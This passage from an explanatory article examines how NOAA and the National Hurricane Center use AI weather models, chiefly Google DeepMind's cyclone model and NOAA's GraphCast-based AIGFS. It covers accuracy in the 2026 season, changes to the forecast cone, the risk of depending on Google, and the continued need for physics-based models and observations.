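| HGEFS | The AI and physics-based ensembles combined | Better than either ensemble alone |

ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports the results for AIGFS, and insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports those for the two ensembles.

NOAA's AIGFS is a fine-tuned Google DeepMind model, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). The model was GraphCast, whose trained weights Google had published. In a description of the project, NOAA says its developers continued training GraphCast on recent NOAA analyses. To create an ensemble, they saved the network at several points during this training and used the slightly different versions as 31 members.

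NOAA estimates that AIGFS uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based GFS, Local 10 reports. That figure presumably covers only running the forecast. NOAA still has to produce the analysis that the forecast starts from, and Google had already done most of the training.

Jacob Carley of NOAA's modeling center told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the improvement would normally have taken five to ten years. NOAA's claims about cyclones concern track. When DeMaria and colleagues tested GraphCast on the 2023 season, its storms were far too weak. According to NHC's list, NOAA trained its versions of GraphCast on weather analyses, without the archive of storm records that Google used for its cyclone model. NOAA's versions are therefore unlikely to match GDMI on intensity. NHC planned to evaluate the AI ensemble during the 2026 season.

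### A larger ensemble and a smaller cone

For 2026 Google offered up to 1,000 forecasts per run instead of 50. NHC's June list still defines GDMI as the average of 50, but averaging more forecasts would improve it very little. If the forecasts' wind speeds have a standard deviation of 20 kt, the sampling error is about 3 kt for an average of 50 and about 0.6 kt for an average of 1,000. Both are small next to the model's typical three-day intensity error of 13 to 15 kt.

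The extra ensemble members should matter more for probabilities. Google and NOAA are testing them in NHC's wind speed probability forecasts, which give the chance that winds of a certain strength will reach a particular place. NHC currently gets these probabilities from a Monte Carlo model, which generates 1,000 random variations on the official forecast, with a spread based on past forecast errors. An ensemble's spread could instead reflect the weather around a particular storm. But in June, Michael Lowry wrote for Local 10 that it was still unclear where the larger ensemble would help.

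NHC's best-known graphic, the forecast cone, also changed. NHC draws a circle around each forecast position, large enough to contain two-thirds of its official track errors from the previous five years, and then encloses the circles in one outline. The storm's center should therefore leave a given circle about one time in three. The National Hurricane Center's figures for 2026, with the 2025 values worked out from the changes it lists, are:

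| Lead time | Atlantic radius, 2025 → 2026 (nautical miles) | Eastern and central Pacific radius, 2025 → 2026 (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 26 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| 24 h | 39 → 39 | 38 → 37 |
| 36 h | 52 → 49 | 50 → 48 |
| 48 h | 67 → 62 | 59 → 56 |
| 60 h | 82 → 77 | 71 → 66 |
| 72 h | 100 → 95 | 83 → 78 |
| 96 h | 142 → 134 | 113 → 106 |
| 120 h | 213 → 200 | 146 → 138 |

The cone is smaller in 2026 because the five seasons used to size its circles now include 2025 instead of 2020. The other four seasons are the same. Of those five seasons, forecasters used the DeepMind model only in 2025, and nobody knows how much of the official forecast's accuracy that year came from the model, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to the smaller cone.

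The National Hurricane Center uses five years of data because a single season can be misleading. Storms that stay in the steady trade winds are fairly easy to predict. Forecast errors grow when many storms reach the westerly winds farther north, as can happen in El Niño years, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm.

The cone also has the same dimensions for every storm of the season, so it doesn't widen when the DeepMind ensemble splits between different tracks. In 2026, NHC began testing a new version that should contain the storm's center 90% of the time. It uses ellipses to account separately for errors in the storm's speed and errors to either side of the forecast track. This would have been useful for Imelda in 2025, when the main difficulty was forecasting the storm's speed.

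### The 2026 season

A very strong El Niño made 2026 quiet in the Atlantic and busy in the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic, and only Isaias became a hurricane. Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reports that the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes, eight of them major.

In James Franklin's figures through September 6, which Lowry published, GDMI predicted storm tracks more accurately than every other publicly available model. At five days, its track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were better than both. The comparison leaves out ECMWF's physics-based and AI models. It also includes no Atlantic hurricane, since Isaias formed in October.

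The 30% lead is much larger than GDMI's 6% lead at five days across both basins in 2025. The Pacific storms probably explain part of the difference, since GDMI's five-day lead in 2025 also came from the Pacific. Even so, the gap was strikingly wide for a year when forecasters knew the model's record and had it in their track consensus.

One reason may be that forecasters give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in early September, illustrates this tradeoff. Its track shifted significantly east in the last 72 hours before its closest approach. Lowry reports that GDMI had substantially smaller track errors than any other guidance, including NHC's forecast, but that its forecasts at first shifted far more from run to run than NHC's did. An emergency manager has to decide on an evacuation before the average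 error is known. If the latest run has swung toward the coast, the manager needs to know whether the next one will swing back.

Isaias, the first hurricane to hit the US mainland after NHC began using the model, came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October as a Category 2. According to Meszaros, conventional models at first predicted a track toward southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Brennan said the DeepMind model forecast the storm's strength less accurately than NHC did. Meszaros gives no error figures, so it's hard to say how large either difference was.

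Some claims made during the season went further than the evidence. FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking* reports officials as saying that the system could let forecasters notify people five days before a hurricane instead of three. NHC already forecasts five days ahead, so the system would have to make five-day forecasts as reliable as three-day ones are now. It did not do so in the Atlantic in 2025, when GDMI's average track error at five days was 173 nautical miles, more than twice the official forecast's error at three days.

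In his statement at the end of the 2026 season, Jacobs credited NOAA's forecasting skill and scientific expertise and didn't mention AI. If NHC keeps to the previous year's schedule, it will publish its full scores for 2026 in spring 2027.

### Other weather services

ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, forecasts tracks well but intensity very badly. In August 2026, ECMWF described a correction it developed with the University of Cambridge. This is the AIFS-TC system that matched Google's intensity forecasts in the tests on 2025 storms. One part of the correction uses summary figures, such as the predicted track and strength. The other is a neural network that uses the predicted wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. Across all oceans, the corrected winds were about 2 kt too low on average. During rapid intensification, the average error fell from about 70 kt to 23 kt.

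This was still a prototype that ECMWF had built for the single AIFS forecast. ECMWF was working on a version for the ensemble, which forecasters find more useful. It planned to run the system in real time and have specialists test it, such as those at Météo-France, the French weather service. Lowry advised readers to remain wary of the AIFS ensemble's intensity forecasts for the rest of the 2026 season.

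The UK Met Office, two of whose scientists helped write the Nature study, is also developing its own model, FastNet. The Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* describes FastNet as joint work with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Like NHC, the Met Office insists on the forecaster's role, which is the subject of *Beyond the forecast* (Ramsdale, 2026). The public seems to agree. In a Met Office survey reported in TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, 11% of people were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts and 30% in traditional methods. The question was about weather forecasts in general, and people who have never knowingly used an AI forecast have little basis for an answer.

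Bermuda's weather service was more cautious. Its deputy director, Francis Kredensor, told The Royal Gazette in February 2026 that it hadn't used the new tools much and would want several seasons of data before deciding whether they improve forecasts for the island (*AI tools being tested for hurricane forecasting*). But when Imelda approached Bermuda in 2025, NHC took GDMI into account in setting its official track, so even a government that read only NHC's advisories was getting a forecast partly based on the AI model.

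The low running cost of AI models could matter more to poorer countries than a gain in accuracy. Carl Schreck of North Carolina State University told The Philadelphia Inquirer that developing countries could run specialized models without the supercomputers that physics-based models need. About 40% of countries lack a warning system that covers several kinds of hazard, according to the United Nations. A cheap model would give forecasters in those countries better information, but they would still need a way to issue warnings and get them to people.

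### Relying on Google

Rick Spinrad, who led NOAA under President Biden, asked what happens if a sole private provider loses its funding or decides to change its product. He was talking about companies that supply weather radar, but NHC is in a similar position with GDMI. The forecast was missing for the first storms of 2025, and Google replaced the tracker that September. The new tracker was better, but a forecaster who had learned how far to trust the model's winds had to learn it again. Lowry told Meszaros that AI models can be updated within months or even weeks, while physics-based models are updated once a year at best, so forecasters will probably have to keep adjusting to such changes.

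The main reply is that Google has published the model's code and trained weights, as it did with GraphCast. If Google stopped sending forecasts, NOAA could run the model itself, and AIGFS shows that it has the staff to adapt one. But NOAA's copy would become outdated as Google developed newer models. By September 2026, Google was already running an experimental 64-member ensemble of its next model, WeatherNext 3. NOAA would also need ECMWF's analyses, or would have to fine-tune the network on its own analyses and test it again.

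NHC's dependence on Google looks like a real but manageable risk, provided NOAA keeps people who know how to run these models. TVCN and IVCN each need only two members, so NHC can still compute these averages if the GDMI forecast is missing, though they will be a little worse. If AIFS-TC does as well in live use as it did in tests, NHC will also have a second source of good AI intensity forecasts, from a public organization.

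### Storms outside the record

AI weather models learn from past weather, so they may fail in conditions unlike any seen before. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in Science Advances. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* reports that two of the three AI models tested beat the physics-based model over all the weather of 2020, but that the physics-based model beat all three on extreme heat. In AlphaGalileo's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says that a model built on the laws of physics can in theory represent situations that have never occurred. The researchers want more testing before anyone uses AI models autonomously in early warning systems.

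NHC doesn't use AI models autonomously, so the warning doesn't apply to what it did in 2025. The theoretical advantage is also hard to realize for hurricanes, because global physics-based models forecast their intensity poorly.

The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes a more direct test, in which researchers removed storms from an AI model's training data to see whether it could still predict them. The model could not predict hurricanes stronger than any it had seen. But when the researchers removed only Atlantic hurricanes and kept Pacific ones, it could still predict strong hurricanes in the Atlantic. That is encouraging for the DeepMind model, which learned from storms in every ocean. It also means Melissa was a weaker test than it might seem. Melissa's 165-kt winds tied the Atlantic record, but the model's training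 period included Hurricane Patricia, which reached 185 kt in the eastern Pacific in 2015.

Chalumeau and colleagues point out that much of the earlier evidence against AI models came from systems that make a single forecast. In their own tests, AI ensembles outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. If the AI models were good only at ordinary weather, the margin should have been smaller near cyclones. However, ECMWF's ensemble predicted peak winds more accurately, and the spread of the AI ensembles didn't reliably match their errors. The tests covered hurricane-strength storms, most of which broke no records.

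*WP-MIP* (2026), a plan for comparing AI, physics-based and hybrid models over the same year, includes a section on extremes. It acknowledges that one year offers only a limited sample of these events, which makes it hard to test how well models forecast them. The planners intend to choose cases from catalogs of extreme events.

### Whether to keep paying for physics-based models

A finance ministry might well ask why it should keep buying supercomputers if an AI model forecasts tracks better with 0.3% of the computing. One reason is that AI models still depend on them. The DeepMind model needs a fresh analysis for every run, and ECMWF can't produce one without its physics-based model. Lowry therefore expects the two kinds of model to keep working together.

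Observations are just as necessary, because NHC uses aircraft and satellite measurements both to adjust GDMI and to score it afterwards. Cutting them would make the AI forecasts worse and the decline harder to detect. The risk is real because the Weather Service lost hundreds of employees to firings, resignations and retirements in 2025, though NOAA has since pledged to refill many of the posts.

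This argument supports keeping the observations and the system that turns them into an analysis, but not necessarily every physics-based forecast an agency now runs. The better evidence for keeping those forecasts is NOAA's finding that the combined ensemble beats both the AI ensemble and the physics-based one. HAFS also had smaller intensity errors than GDMI at four and five days in the eastern Pacific in 2025.

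NOAA has continued to invest in the GFS and HAFS. It planned to release a new version of the GFS in October 2026, which it says improves cyclone track forecasts. NOAA announced in *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026) that it would feed measurements from small drones into HAFS for the first time, after its researchers found that such data can improve intensity forecasts by 10%. It is also using machine learning to check radar data from its hurricane aircraft, which yields over 25% more usable data than the current method.

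The older regional models are harder to justify, though their scores are mixed. HWRF did badly on long-range Atlantic tracks in 2025 but about as well as GDMI on rapid intensification, and NHC still includes it in its intensity consensus.
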